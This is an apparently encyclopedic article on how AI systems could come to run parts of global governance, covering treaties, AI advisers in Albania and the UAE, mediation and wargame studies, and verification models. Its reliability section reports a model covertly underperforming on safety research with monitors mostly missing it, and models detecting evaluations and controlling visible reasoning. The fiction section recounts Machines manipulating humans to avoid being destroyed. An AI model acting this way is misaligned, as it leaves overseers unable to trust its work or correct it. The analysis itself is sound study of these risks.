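# Scenarios in which AI systems run global governance, and the conditions that would produce them

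## What it would mean for AI to run global governance

Global governance is the body of treaties, organisations, courts, standards and informal practices through which states and others settle matters that cross borders, without a world government. Artificial intelligence (AI) could inform the diplomats who negotiate within this system, propose terms to them, apply the rules they agree on, or set rules of its own. Fiction writers have described machines running the world since at least 1950, and international lawyers now study how far software could make or apply international law.

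### How global governance works now

Scholars define global governance broadly. Furendal and Lundgren (2026), in *Introduction to the Handbook on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, include informal norms and networks as well as formal institutions. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, count companies and civil-society groups among the participants, and distinguish hard law, such as treaties, from soft law, such as guidelines, technical standards and codes of conduct. Soft law is not binding, but it can shape how states behave.

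Hard law between states rests largely on consent. A treaty binds the states that join it and, with narrow exceptions, no others. Many treaties let a member leave after a period of notice. Customary law, which comes from practice that states generally accept as binding, is harder to escape.

States set up international organisations to do what they cannot easily do alone. On one account that Tallberg and colleagues describe, governments want to overcome three obstacles: they know too little about each other, they cannot make their promises fully credible, and negotiating every question afresh takes too much effort. A rival account stresses power, holding that strong states design organisations to produce the outcomes they prefer. Under either account, the organisation gets its powers from states. Lawyers call this the doctrine of attributed powers, and *Notes on the Attributed Powers* cites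 the view that it simply means an organisation may act only as far as states have empowered it.

In practice, international bodies are limited by what states have agreed to. When the World Health Organization asked whether a state's use of nuclear weapons in war would break international law, the International Court of Justice (1996) declined to answer because the question was not sufficiently connected to the functions states had given the health agency. The court can decide a dispute between two countries only if both have accepted its jurisdiction.

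Enforcement also depends mostly on states. The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions, but national customs officers and banks carry them out, and any of the five permanent members can veto the order. In a World Trade Organization dispute, the last resort is usually permission for the winning country to raise its own tariffs against the loser. An AI system that took over an international organisation's work would therefore start with powers lent by states and no police force of its own.

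### Four levels of AI authority

Four levels cover most of the range of authority AI could hold in such a system. As an adviser, it informs the people who decide. As a mediator, it proposes terms to the parties. As an administrator, it applies rules that people set. As a ruler, it sets rules that people cannot in practice reverse.

In a hypothetical dispute, two neighbouring countries have joined a treaty that caps methane emissions from gas fields. Methane, a strong greenhouse gas and the main component of natural gas, leaks from wells and pipelines. One country accuses the other of exceeding its cap. The accused country replies that the estimates are too high and that part of the gas came from across the border.

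| Level of AI authority | Who measures | Who proposes | Who decides | Who enforces | Who can reverse the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | National agencies and satellite operators, with AI estimates of the leak | Diplomats | The two governments | Each government on its own territory | Either government |
| Mediator | The same bodies, which share their data with the AI system | The AI system | The two governments, which accept or refuse the terms | Each government on its own territory | The two governments, by renegotiating |
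| Administrator | The AI system, by a method in the treaty | The AI system, within a formula in the treaty | The AI system, which finds a breach and sets the payment | The AI system draws on deposits that both governments paid in advance; states must refill them | A human appeal panel, or the governments by amending or leaving the treaty |
| Ruler | The AI system, through sensors it controls | The AI system | The AI system, which also sets the cap | The AI system, through control of pipelines or payments | Nobody, in practice |

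Even the adviser has some power, because its estimate may settle the dispute before the diplomats meet if neither ministry can check it. A mediator can also choose which compromise the parties see first. With an administrator, governments give up the decision in individual cases but keep control of the rule, much as they do when they accept a court's jurisdiction.

Whether an AI system is an administrator or a ruler depends on the last column, and you can't tell which it is from the legal text alone. Suppose both countries have closed their own monitoring agencies and their gas trade cannot run without the AI system's certificates. They would have lost most of their ability to withdraw from the treaty, even if it still allows them to.

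### Formal authority, practical authority and seizure

That gap between formal and practical authority already exists inside national governments. Erman and Furendal (2023) note in *On the Normative Importance of the Distinction* that in many public decisions, an AI system makes a recommendation and a person formally decides. If the person almost always follows the recommendation, the system is formally an adviser but functions more like an administrator. An AI system could also have formal authority without practical authority, for example if a treaty gave an AI arbiter full power to rule on methane claims and governments ignored its rulings.

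Authority can also shift without being formally granted. Contrario ICL's *Code of War* (2026) argues that contracts between governments and AI companies increasingly set the working rules for the use of force, because the companies decide whether to build limits into military AI systems. This authority belongs to the companies, not the machines. It is also less secure than the argument implies, because a state that can exclude a supplier keeps considerable practical authority. During a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, the Pentagon designated it a "supply chain risk" and shut it out of defence procurement, a step that then came before the courts.

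How an AI system gets authority is separate from how much it has. Governments can hand authority over by agreeing to a treaty that assigns it, and officials can hand it over by habit without ever deciding to. Authority can also be seized against the will of those who held it, either by a government or company that commands a powerful AI system or by the system itself. These two kinds of seizure may look alike at first to the people who lose control, but if a government or company is responsible, there are still humans to bargain with.

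### Governing AI and governing by AI

The phrase "AI governance" covers two activities, which Erman and Furendal call governance of AI and governance by AI. The European Union's AI Act, which regulates how companies develop and use the technology, is an example of governance of AI. A welfare office that uses software to detect fraud is governing by AI, or at least with its help.

Most proposals for international bodies concern the governance of AI. The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions* reviews forty-nine proposals for new institutions, from scientific panels to agencies that would enforce restrictions. People could staff all of these bodies without giving any authority to an AI system. Governing AI can overlap with using AI to govern, since states might use AI to check compliance with a treaty about AI. But agreement on such a treaty would be little evidence that the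 same states would let software judge a claim about methane emissions.

The distinction also bears on legitimacy, meaning the right to rule. Erman and Furendal distinguish between authorised and mandated bodies. Authorised bodies, such as parliaments, receive power directly from citizens and set a society's aims. Mandated bodies, such as administrative agencies, receive delegated power and carry out those aims. They argue that an AI system could legitimately become a mandated body, for example by deciding benefit claims within a framework that people have set, but not an authorised one, however good its decisions. This is because democracy requires that those who must obey the rules take part as equals in making them.

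One objection is that citizens could vote to authorise an AI system, as they now authorise members of parliament. Erman and Furendal reply that this assumes an agenda already exists, whereas the people bound by the rules should also set the agenda. This reply will not persuade someone who thinks citizens may delegate agenda-setting and later take it back. It has more force against a ruler, because citizens can no longer take that power back. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*, Erman and Furendal (2024) extend the argument to the global level and conclude that handing certain forms of decision-making to AI would damage legitimacy. Their conclusion is about what ought to happen, and governments have often accepted arrangements that political philosophers would reject.

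### A short history of the idea

In Isaac Asimov's science-fiction story "The Evitable Conflict", collected in *I, Robot* (1950), four supercomputers, the Machines, direct the world economy, one for each region of the Earth. The World Co-ordinator, Stephen Byerley, finds small faults in their work: too much steel, a two-month delay to a canal in Mexico, and falling output at a Spanish mercury mine. He suspects that members of an anti-Machine society are ignoring instructions, which the Machines cannot enforce.

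The robot expert Susan Calvin offers a different explanation, though she admits it is a guess and the Machines will not confirm it. She thinks the Machine treats each act of disobedience as data and adjusts its later instructions so that the disobedient manager still ends up doing what the plan required. In her account, the Machines caused the slight faults deliberately, to remove from influence the people most likely to destroy them, because losing the Machines would do humanity great harm. If Calvin is right, Asimov's Machines are officially advisers but in practice rule the world, though no one gave them that position.

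The philosopher Nick Bostrom later introduced the abstract concept of a "singleton" for orders of this kind. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. This agency could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best human experts at nearly all intellectual tasks. A superintelligence might stay almost invisible in daily life and enforce only a few background conditions, such as security.

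A singleton is attractive because it could end arms races and other failures of coordination between rival powers. The danger, as Bostrom puts it, is that all the eggs are in one basket. When one state among many goes bad, its people can emigrate and its competitors can overtake it or serve as models for reform, but none of this is possible under a bad singleton.

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a temporary AI ruler to give humanity time to work out what kind of superhuman AI it wanted. The ruler would be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches people across most intellectual work. It would be somewhat more intelligent than humans and connected to worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots. It would block dangerous technologies and help to end disease and scarcity, but avoid actions that a strong majority of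 people would oppose. Within 200 years, a figure Goertzel calls somewhat arbitrary, it would cede control to a more intelligent AI.

The case for a nanny AI rests on the premises that nobody can practicably halt technology, that small groups will be able to do ever more damage with ever fewer resources, that human monitoring will not keep up, and that a permanent ban on new technology would be undesirable. Critics attack the further premise that a nanny would be much easier to build than a safe superintelligence. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon replied that a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the same problems, according to Alignment Forum's *Nanny AI*.

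Goertzel concedes that designers cannot state the nanny's goals perfectly and that it might misinterpret even the instruction to stay open to correction. The expiry date is one of those goals, so the promise that the rule will end is only as reliable as the rest of the design. Goertzel (2012), in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, also considers a version with no expiry date, which would hold off superhuman AI forever.

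In *International Law Does Not Compute* (2019), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas takes up the narrower question of how AI affects existing international law and distinguishes three effects.

- **Development:** AI creates situations that existing law does not fit, and states patch the law. Tallberg and colleagues give the example of the 1968 Vienna road traffic convention, to which a 2015 amendment added provisions relevant to autonomous vehicles.
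- **Displacement:** automated systems take over work that legal institutions now do.
- **Destruction:** AI erodes a body of law, because the gaps prove hard to patch or because new strategic capabilities give powerful states less reason to comply.

Displacement is the effect that amounts to governance by AI. *AI, Governance Displacement, and the (De)Fragmentation of International Law* (Maas, 2021) divides it into automated rule-making and arbitration, automated monitoring and enforcement, and the replacement of law by systems that control behaviour directly. In the methane dispute, these could be software that drafts the settlement, software that issues a fine when a satellite detects a plume, and a pipeline valve that closes before anyone can exceed the cap. Because the valve prevents breaches, governments would have none to argue about or justify.

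In 2019 Maas judged that the prospects for displacement "look slim" and saw more danger in destruction. Any part of that judgement that relied on the limits of software at the time is now outdated. The point about powerful states still holds, since more capable AI gives them more to gain by acting on their own. The three effects return in Maas's 2025 book, and Rayón-Viña (2026), in *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance*, considers destruction perhaps the most important of them. Rayón-Viña also criticises the book for treating the struggle over who gains and loses from each legal reform only in passing.

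### Scenarios, forecasts and drivers

A scenario describes a possible future, usually without a probability, so that people can test their plans against it. A forecast states how likely an event is to happen by a given date. A driver is a condition or trend that makes a particular route to a future more likely.

*Dystopian International Law*, an essay by a professor at the University of Reading, is a scenario in this sense. It imagines where the international legal system could go after its present crisis, and says that nobody can know. Bostrom comes closer to a forecast. He thinks intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually, but he gives no date, so no events could prove him wrong, and the singleton need not be an AI. Some works mix scenario and forecast, such as AI 2027, a dated narrative of an AI race beginning in 2025.

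A plausible story can still be improbable. If a story requires five events, and each has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the probability of the whole story is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Adding a sixth event with the same chance lowers it to about 12%. Yet the extra event may make the story more convincing, because it explains how one thing led to another. People who therefore judge the longer story more likely are committing what psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

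An outcome that several scenarios share is more likely than any one of those scenarios. If three mutually exclusive scenarios each have a 10% chance, and all end with AI in charge of some part of world affairs, the chance of that outcome is at least 30%. Finding flaws in one scenario therefore does little to rule out the outcome.

AI systems could gain authority over global governance in three ways: states could agree to it, one AI project could become dominant, or officials could gradually come to rely on AI without ever deciding to give up control. Five factors affect all three routes, and each can make AI authority more or less likely: the ability of AI systems, rivalry over the rules for AI, the weakening of international institutions, climate pressure, and the consent of people and governments.

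## What AI already does in diplomacy and government, and how well

In late 2026, governments and international bodies use AI mainly for advice. The clearest examples of automated administration are formulas that release disaster money when a forecast crosses a threshold, most of them simpler than modern AI. Albania and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) have given AI systems titles that normally belong to politicians, but in both countries people keep the legal power to decide.

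| Use | Level of authority | What the system settles | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, translation and consultation software in foreign ministries and UN bodies | Adviser | Nothing formally | The official who uses it |
| Forecast triggers for disaster money | Administrator | Whether a payment agreed in advance goes out | The fund or insurer that runs the scheme |
| AI arbitrator for construction disputes | Adviser, close to administrator | The first draft of a binding award | The human arbitrator who signs it |
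| Diella, Albania's AI "minister" | Adviser | Nothing formally; it processes procurement data | Human officials |
| UAE cabinet adviser and lawmaking system | Adviser | Nothing formally; it recommends and drafts | Ministers and legal specialists |
| UAE agents for routine services | Administrator, in part planned | Applications with fixed criteria, such as trade licences | The responsible agency, after an objection |

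### Drafting, translation and consultation

Foreign ministries first used AI to work with text, which takes up much of diplomats' time. In 2024 the US State Department introduced StateChat, an internal chatbot that drafts, summarises and translates. Reuters reported in June 2025 that the department also planned to use it to help choose the members of panels that decide on diplomats' promotions. Errors in that task would be harder to catch than a bad translation, which an official can correct before sending, because a diplomat who misses a promotion may never learn how software shaped the panel.

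The World Intellectual Property Organization, the UN agency for patents and trademarks, built its own translation software for patent documents and a speech-to-text system for its meetings, and shared both with other international bodies.

UN mediators have also used AI to consult more people than they could meet in person. In June 2020 the UN envoy for Yemen consulted more than 500 Yemenis online over two days. In consultations of this kind, participants type answers to a question and rate a sample of other people's answers. The software then estimates how the participants who didn't see an answer would have rated it, and ranks the answers. The envoy can ignore the ranking, but it determines which of several hundred answers the envoy is likely to read.

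### Payments triggered by forecasts

Disaster aid usually arrives after the disaster because donors wait for evidence of need. With a forecast trigger, donors agree in advance on a sum, how it will be used and the forecast threshold for releasing it. In Bangladesh in July 2020, the UN's emergency fund released about $5 million before floods on the Jamuna river peaked. A ten-day forecast of severe flooding triggered the preparations, and a five-day forecast triggered the release of aid.

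*Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021) compared households that received this early cash with similar households that did not. Recipients were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood, and they were still eating better three months later.

These schemes mostly rely on weather and river models rather than on the language models behind chatbots. They matter here because officials have agreed not to reconsider each payment when the forecast arrives. The political choice is where to set the threshold, since a low one makes the fund pay for floods that never come and a high one leaves some real floods without money.

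In 2016, an error in an insurer's model delayed a drought payment to Malawi. The government had paid nearly $5 million for cover from African Risk Capacity, an insurance scheme linked to the African Union. Drought left more than six million people short of food, but the scheme's model estimated far too little damage to trigger a payment. Investigators later found that farmers had switched to a maize that matured faster than the one in the model, which changed the weeks when lack of rain did the most harm. The insurer corrected the assumption and agreed to pay about $8 million, months after the government had declared an emergency. ActionAid (2017), in *The Wrong Model for Resilience*, argued that the money came too late and that the premium would have done more good if spent elsewhere.

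The computer had applied the agreed method correctly. Malawi got the decision changed because it had its own evidence of hunger and people at the insurer could reopen the case. The countries in the methane dispute would also need their own evidence and someone able to reopen the case.

### An AI arbitrator

In commercial arbitration, two companies agree to have a private arbitrator settle their dispute instead of a court, and they accept the decision, called an award, as binding. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued entirely in writing. Its developers drew on more than 1,500 past construction awards. Both sides must opt in. The system summarises their claims, lets them check the summary and drafts an award. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and signs it.

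The system is formally an adviser, but its practical authority depends on how often the human arbitrator changes its draft. Arbitrators have an incentive to edit lightly because the service is supposed to save time and money.

Arbitration could make AI decisions enforceable across borders more easily than most legal procedures could. More than 170 states have joined the 1958 New York Convention, which requires their courts to enforce foreign arbitral awards unless one of a few narrow grounds for refusal applies. Judges do not normally review whether the arbitrator got the facts right. But the arrangement depends on two companies agreeing to arbitrate disputes over one contract, and states rarely give such open-ended consent on matters they consider vital.

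### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI system, as a cabinet member who would oversee all public procurement. According to the Tirana Times, Rama described the system as immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, and promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption". Diella began as a chatbot. According to Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, Albania's National Agency for the Information Society built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI.

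The president's decree made Rama personally responsible for Diella. Opposition MPs, 39 in total, asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the relevant provisions, and the court rejected the request on 8 October 2026. In its announcement, which Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) prints in full, the court said that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers.

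The full reasoning followed in November. As Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports, the court held that Diella is a platform for processing procurement data, and neither a minister nor a ministry. It said the rules on who may become a minister do not apply to Diella, because it is not a person and has no legal capacity. Two dissenting judges would have struck down the provisions.

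The government won the case because the court found that Diella had none of the authority its title implied. The court found that it had no jurisdiction on any of the three grounds it considered, so it did not decide whether Albania could lawfully let software choose the winner of a tender.

Albania has not yet reached that point. In a speech that the Media and Information Agency published as *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said the government was ready to begin building its new electronic procurement system. Diella would compile a file on each bidder from more than 40 public registers and supervise steps from technical specifications to bid evaluation. In its summary, the agency adds that humans will still make the decisions. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, aims to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of next year, according to the agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale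 në prokurimet publike*.

Rama's speech also contains figures that weaken the case for an AI minister. In 2012, 31% of Albania's procurement procedures were negotiated directly, without an open call for bids. By last year, before the new system existed, that share had fallen to 2.4%.

Prosecutors are investigating the agency that built Diella over an alleged scheme to rig its own tenders, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). Politiko's *A criminal group at the head of the AKSHI* reports that eight people are accused and that the agency's director and deputy director are under house arrest. Prosecutors also say suspects used intimidation and violence to make competing companies withdraw their appeals, the Tirana Times reports. These allegations concern people rather than the software. If they are true, they show a limit to the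 original promise, because even though nobody can bribe a program, people can still threaten bidders before their bids reach it or corrupt the officials who maintain it.

### The United Arab Emirates' programme

The UAE has gone further than Albania in making AI a routine part of government. In April 2025 its cabinet created a Regulatory Intelligence Office to run an AI system for lawmaking. The system would speed up the legislative process by up to 70%, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet*. In June 2025 the government announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would join the cabinet and the boards of all federal bodies and government companies as an advisory member from January 2026 (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE government*).

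The lawmaking system is still in development. Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026) reports a speech of 20 November by the cabinet's secretary-general, Mariam Al Hammadi, who said the government hopes to make it available next year. The system would link laws to court judgments, public services and public opinion, track how each law works in practice, look for gaps, and propose drafts for specialists to review. Al Hammadi repeated the 70% figure, which after nineteen months is still only a target.

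The use of AI to advise ministers has moved faster. In September 2026 the UAE cabinet approved a system of 32 AI assistants that analyse policies and legislation, make recommendations and follow up on decisions, according to Al Amir's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*. Ministers can reject any recommendation, but judging the assistants' practical authority would require knowing how often ministers do so, and whether they have the time and staff to work out an alternative.

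A UAE decree-law of December 2026 allows federal bodies to use AI in carrying out their functions and making decisions without an amendment to each underlying law, according to Al Amir's *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities*. AI may analyse and recommend, but it may not exercise discretionary powers. Human oversight must be proportionate to the risk and to the system's autonomy. People must be told when AI played a substantive part in preparing a decision that affects them legally, and they keep their existing rights to challenge it.

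The ban on discretion still allows AI administrators. Al Hammadi gave the example of an AI agent that processes and issues a trade licence, which involves little discretion when every qualified applicant must receive one. She said applicants should be able to find out who is responsible and contest a wrong or biased decision. The government wants to shift half of its work to such agents within two years, and in May 2026 the cabinet approved the first list of services to convert, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*. Licensing agents are the least conspicuous part of the programme but may transfer the most authority to AI, because they decide cases while the cabinet's assistants only comment on them.

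Both countries are using AI in domestic government. A national government can order its agencies to adopt a system and later to switch it off, but no treaty body has that power over its members.

### Mediation and persuasion

The best-known test of AI as a mediator used the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers named after the German philosopher of public debate. For *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) recruited more than 5,000 people in Britain and put them in small groups to consider divisive policy questions.

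Each member first wrote an opinion. A language model used these to draft many possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system then held a simulated election among the drafts and showed the group the winners. Members criticised the leading statement, and the system used their criticisms to revise it.

Participants preferred the AI system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference, and rated the AI's statements as clearer and fairer. The groups were less divided afterwards. The revised statements included minority criticisms without abandoning the majority's position. A virtual citizens' assembly, with members chosen to resemble the British population, gave similar results.

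The margin is modest, and the human mediators were other participants with a cash incentive, not professionals. The task was also easier than diplomacy because participants only had to endorse a paragraph, not pay for it or defend it to a parliament. In the methane dispute, each government would have reason to misstate its position to shift the compromise in its favor, and the experiment did not test whether the system could withstand that. Some political theorists would add that participants never spoke to one another, so they reached agreement without having to justify themselves to the people they disagreed with.

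A more recent result makes endorsement a weaker measure of good mediation. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. If a system is that persuasive, two parties may accept its terms because it argues well, even when better terms were available. A government that depends on an AI mediator would need its own advisers to assess the offer, and a small state is likely to have fewer of them.

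### Simulated crises

Researchers have tested AI on foreign policy mostly by having it play national leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models, one at a time, by putting copies of each in charge of eight fictional countries for fourteen turns. The available actions ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated at times, in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

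*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared how 214 national-security experts and several AI models responded to the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but differed on particular military actions. The results also depended on which model was used and whether it chose directly or first simulated a discussion among advisers.

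For a treaty, bias between countries is a more direct concern than nuclear escalation. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen et al., 2025) tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios, varying the countries involved. The models often recommended less escalation and intervention for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. Developers probably did not intend this, but a government that lost a case before an AI administrator could cite such results and reasonably ask for proof that the system would have treated its rival the same way.

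The problem persists in newer models. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three of them against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the games. No model chose to surrender or accommodate its opponent, though some reduced the level of violence. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive when there was a deadline.

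None of these experiments shows what an AI system would do with real weapons. The designers chose the rules, and human players also take risks in games that they would avoid in life. But the models' sensitivity to framing does carry over to administration. A court should reach the same result whether or not its calendar is full, and these models changed their decisions over differences about that minor.

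### Long tasks and good work

AI systems can now work alone long enough to handle a substantial case. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures this by a "time horizon", which is the number of hours a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, 2026) puts the time horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It was about one hour in March 2025 and is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

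A success rate of one half is far too low for a treaty administrator, and AI systems reach higher rates only on shorter tasks. METR's tasks are also largely software problems, whose answers a computer can often check. Many questions under a treaty have no definitive answer to check against, such as whether a government made a reasonable effort to repair a leaking pipeline.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six recent models on work closer to that kind in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). It gave them tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against the employee standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two are roughly level on Epoch's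 index of benchmarks. States that chose an AI administrator by benchmark scores could easily choose the weaker model.

The models relied on their first attempts, had trouble picking out the key findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people. An AI administrator biased toward its own work would be a poor judge of appeals against its decisions, so the treaty would have to send those appeals elsewhere.

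AI is improving quickly, so these results may soon be out of date. At METR's rate of doubling, the time horizon would grow about tenfold in a year. Ability may soon stop being the main obstacle to AI administration. It will then matter more whether governments can tell when a capable system is doing its work badly.

### What reliability means for a treaty

*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 16% of the graded items when the instructions presented the work as AI capabilities research, and about 10% when they presented it as safety research. An earlier model showed essentially no gap. OpenAI linked the drop to ethical doubts in the model's reasoning but did not find the exact cause, and its monitors mostly missed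 the behaviour. OpenAI argues that an open refusal would have been right for many of the tasks.

A treaty could cope with an AI administrator that openly refused cases, because a human panel could take them. Hidden underperformance is much harder to deal with. Suppose the AI did slightly worse work on cases involving a particular kind of country or penalty, and the gap were as large as the one OpenAI found. By a standard sample-size calculation, an auditor would need about 490 of those cases and 490 others to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% significance level. A treaty that produced twenty disputes a year, split evenly between the two groups, would take 49 years to supply them.

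Auditors could instead run thousands of invented disputes through the system, but this works only if the system behaves the same way in tests as in real cases. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, found that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a system pursues the goals its designers or principals intend. Such a model may still behave the same way in real use, but good test results give states less assurance that it will.

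The institute also found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked. Other methods of oversight cannot yet fully replace monitoring that reasoning. If an AI administrator gave written reasons for an award, as courts and arbitrators do, the losing government could check whether the argument was sound. But even a sound argument would be weak evidence of how the system actually reached its decision.

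Treaty drafters can reduce this problem by giving the system less to judge. If the treaty fixes the formula and both countries hold the same satellite data, either can redo the calculation, and a hidden fault in the AI system would show up as a different number. But both countries would have to keep paying for their own experts and monitoring agencies, which uses up part of the savings that made an AI administrator attractive. The approach also fails for questions of judgement, such as what counts as a reasonable effort to repair a pipeline, because two honest experts may disagree, and a different answer would not show that the system was faulty.

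## Handing authority to AI by international agreement

A treaty is the most open way for AI to gain authority over global governance, because governments have to write down what they are giving away. Two states might want a deal because both would gain if both held back, but neither may trust the other to keep it. If human inspectors are too slow, or the host government suspects them of spying, the two governments might ask an AI system to monitor compliance, judge breaches or enforce penalties.

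Most published scenarios of this kind involve a treaty about AI itself, usually one between the United States and China to slow its development. AI then enforces the treaty's restrictions on AI.

### Why human inspectors may not be enough

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests but disagreed over how many on-site inspections a year each would accept, as Daley recalls in *Proving the Negative* (2026). Seismographs could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, and asked for seven visits. The Soviet government, which saw inspection as a cover for espionage, offered three. That August the two countries signed a treaty that left underground tests legal.

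Limits on AI would raise a similar problem. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board, treats computing power as one of the most promising things to verify, partly because frontier developers cannot do without it. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, but only if governments let them into the data centres. Counting chips would still not show what they are computing. To learn whether a data centre is serving customers or training a forbidden model, an inspector would have to see some of the operator's most valuable secrets.

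Software has an advantage here over human inspectors, who cannot forget what they have seen. A program could read the complete logs, report only whether a forbidden training run took place, and leave nothing behind once the operator deletes it. Both governments would still need proof that the program sends out nothing beyond that report.

Such tools are not ready to deploy. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause AI training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Diplomacy is even less advanced. In September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries set up an alert system for AI incidents. Beijing had not said whether it would accept, according to *The US has proposed an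 AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### When it pays to keep a treaty

A simple model shows what an enforcer has to achieve. A state that cheats gains *g* if nobody detects it and loses *L* if the enforcer catches it. The enforcer detects cheating with probability *p* and mistakenly punishes a compliant state with probability *f*.

A cheating state can then expect (1 − *p*)*g* − *pL*. A complying state forgoes the gain but still risks a wrongful penalty, so it can expect −*fL*. Compliance is the better choice when:

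*p* > (*g* + *fL*) / (*g* + *L*)

Suppose a state gains 10 if it violates the agreement undetected and loses 30 if it is punished. If the enforcer never punishes complying states, complying is the better choice once the chance of detection exceeds 10/40, or 25%. If the enforcer wrongly punishes 10% of complying states, that threshold rises to 13/40, or 32.5%.

Even the higher figure is far from certainty, which fits a lesson from nuclear arms control. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) concludes from that history that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. A government that rejects any treaty with a loophole may reject one that would have changed its rival's behaviour.

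Harsher penalties lower the threshold, but no penalty can lower it below the enforcer's error rate, because an enforcer that punishes the innocent as often as the guilty gives nobody a reason to comply. Tripling the loss to 90 lowers the threshold to 10% for an enforcer that makes no false accusations, and to 19% for one with an error rate of 10%. False accusations also make the treaty less attractive to join. In the original example, an honest member loses an average of 3 to them, so the treaty's benefits to that member must be worth more than 3.

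The size of the gain from cheating matters even more. If cheating gained a state 1,000 instead of 10, the enforcer would have to catch it 97% of the time. Some people expect the winner of an AI race to gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead in technology and other advantages large enough to allow complete world domination. A state in that position could also refuse to accept the penalty. On these numbers, a methane cap is a much better candidate for AI enforcement than a treaty to stop an AI race, because a state that cheats on methane gains only a little money and others can still punish it afterwards.

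The model leaves out a good deal, including governments that break treaties to please voters at home. It also assumes that both sides know *p* and *f*. A government's decision to cheat depends on how likely it thinks detection is, so an AI system that catches nearly every violation will deter few governments from cheating until it has a record that outsiders can check.

### What an AI enforcer changes

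An AI system could raise the chance of detection by watching continuously, whereas human inspectors visit a few times a year. But continuous monitoring creates more chances for false accusations. A monitor that makes a false accusation in one check out of 1,000, on average, has a 63% chance of making at least one over 1,000 checks. Unless someone reviews the alarms before any penalty follows, even a very accurate system could produce a high value of *f*.

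Measurement error makes an agreement harder to enforce. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Dean and Larsen propose that AI companies log how they use their computing power, so that auditors can check how much goes into making AI more capable. They judge their basic method too weak to withstand companies determined to cheat, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If the enforcer punishes measured overruns smaller than the error, it will penalize honest companies, but if it ignores them, companies will know how much they can safely cheat.

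AI could also make punishment more certain. Suppose inspectors detect 40% of cheating, but states vote to impose a penalty after only half of the findings. A cheat faces a 20% chance of punishment, which is below the 25% threshold, so cheating is worthwhile. If software automatically deducts the penalty from deposits that both governments paid in advance, the chance rises to 40%. But the software would also impose penalties for mistaken findings just as promptly. When an insurer's model wrongly withheld Malawi's drought payment, the country received the money only because people could reopen the case.

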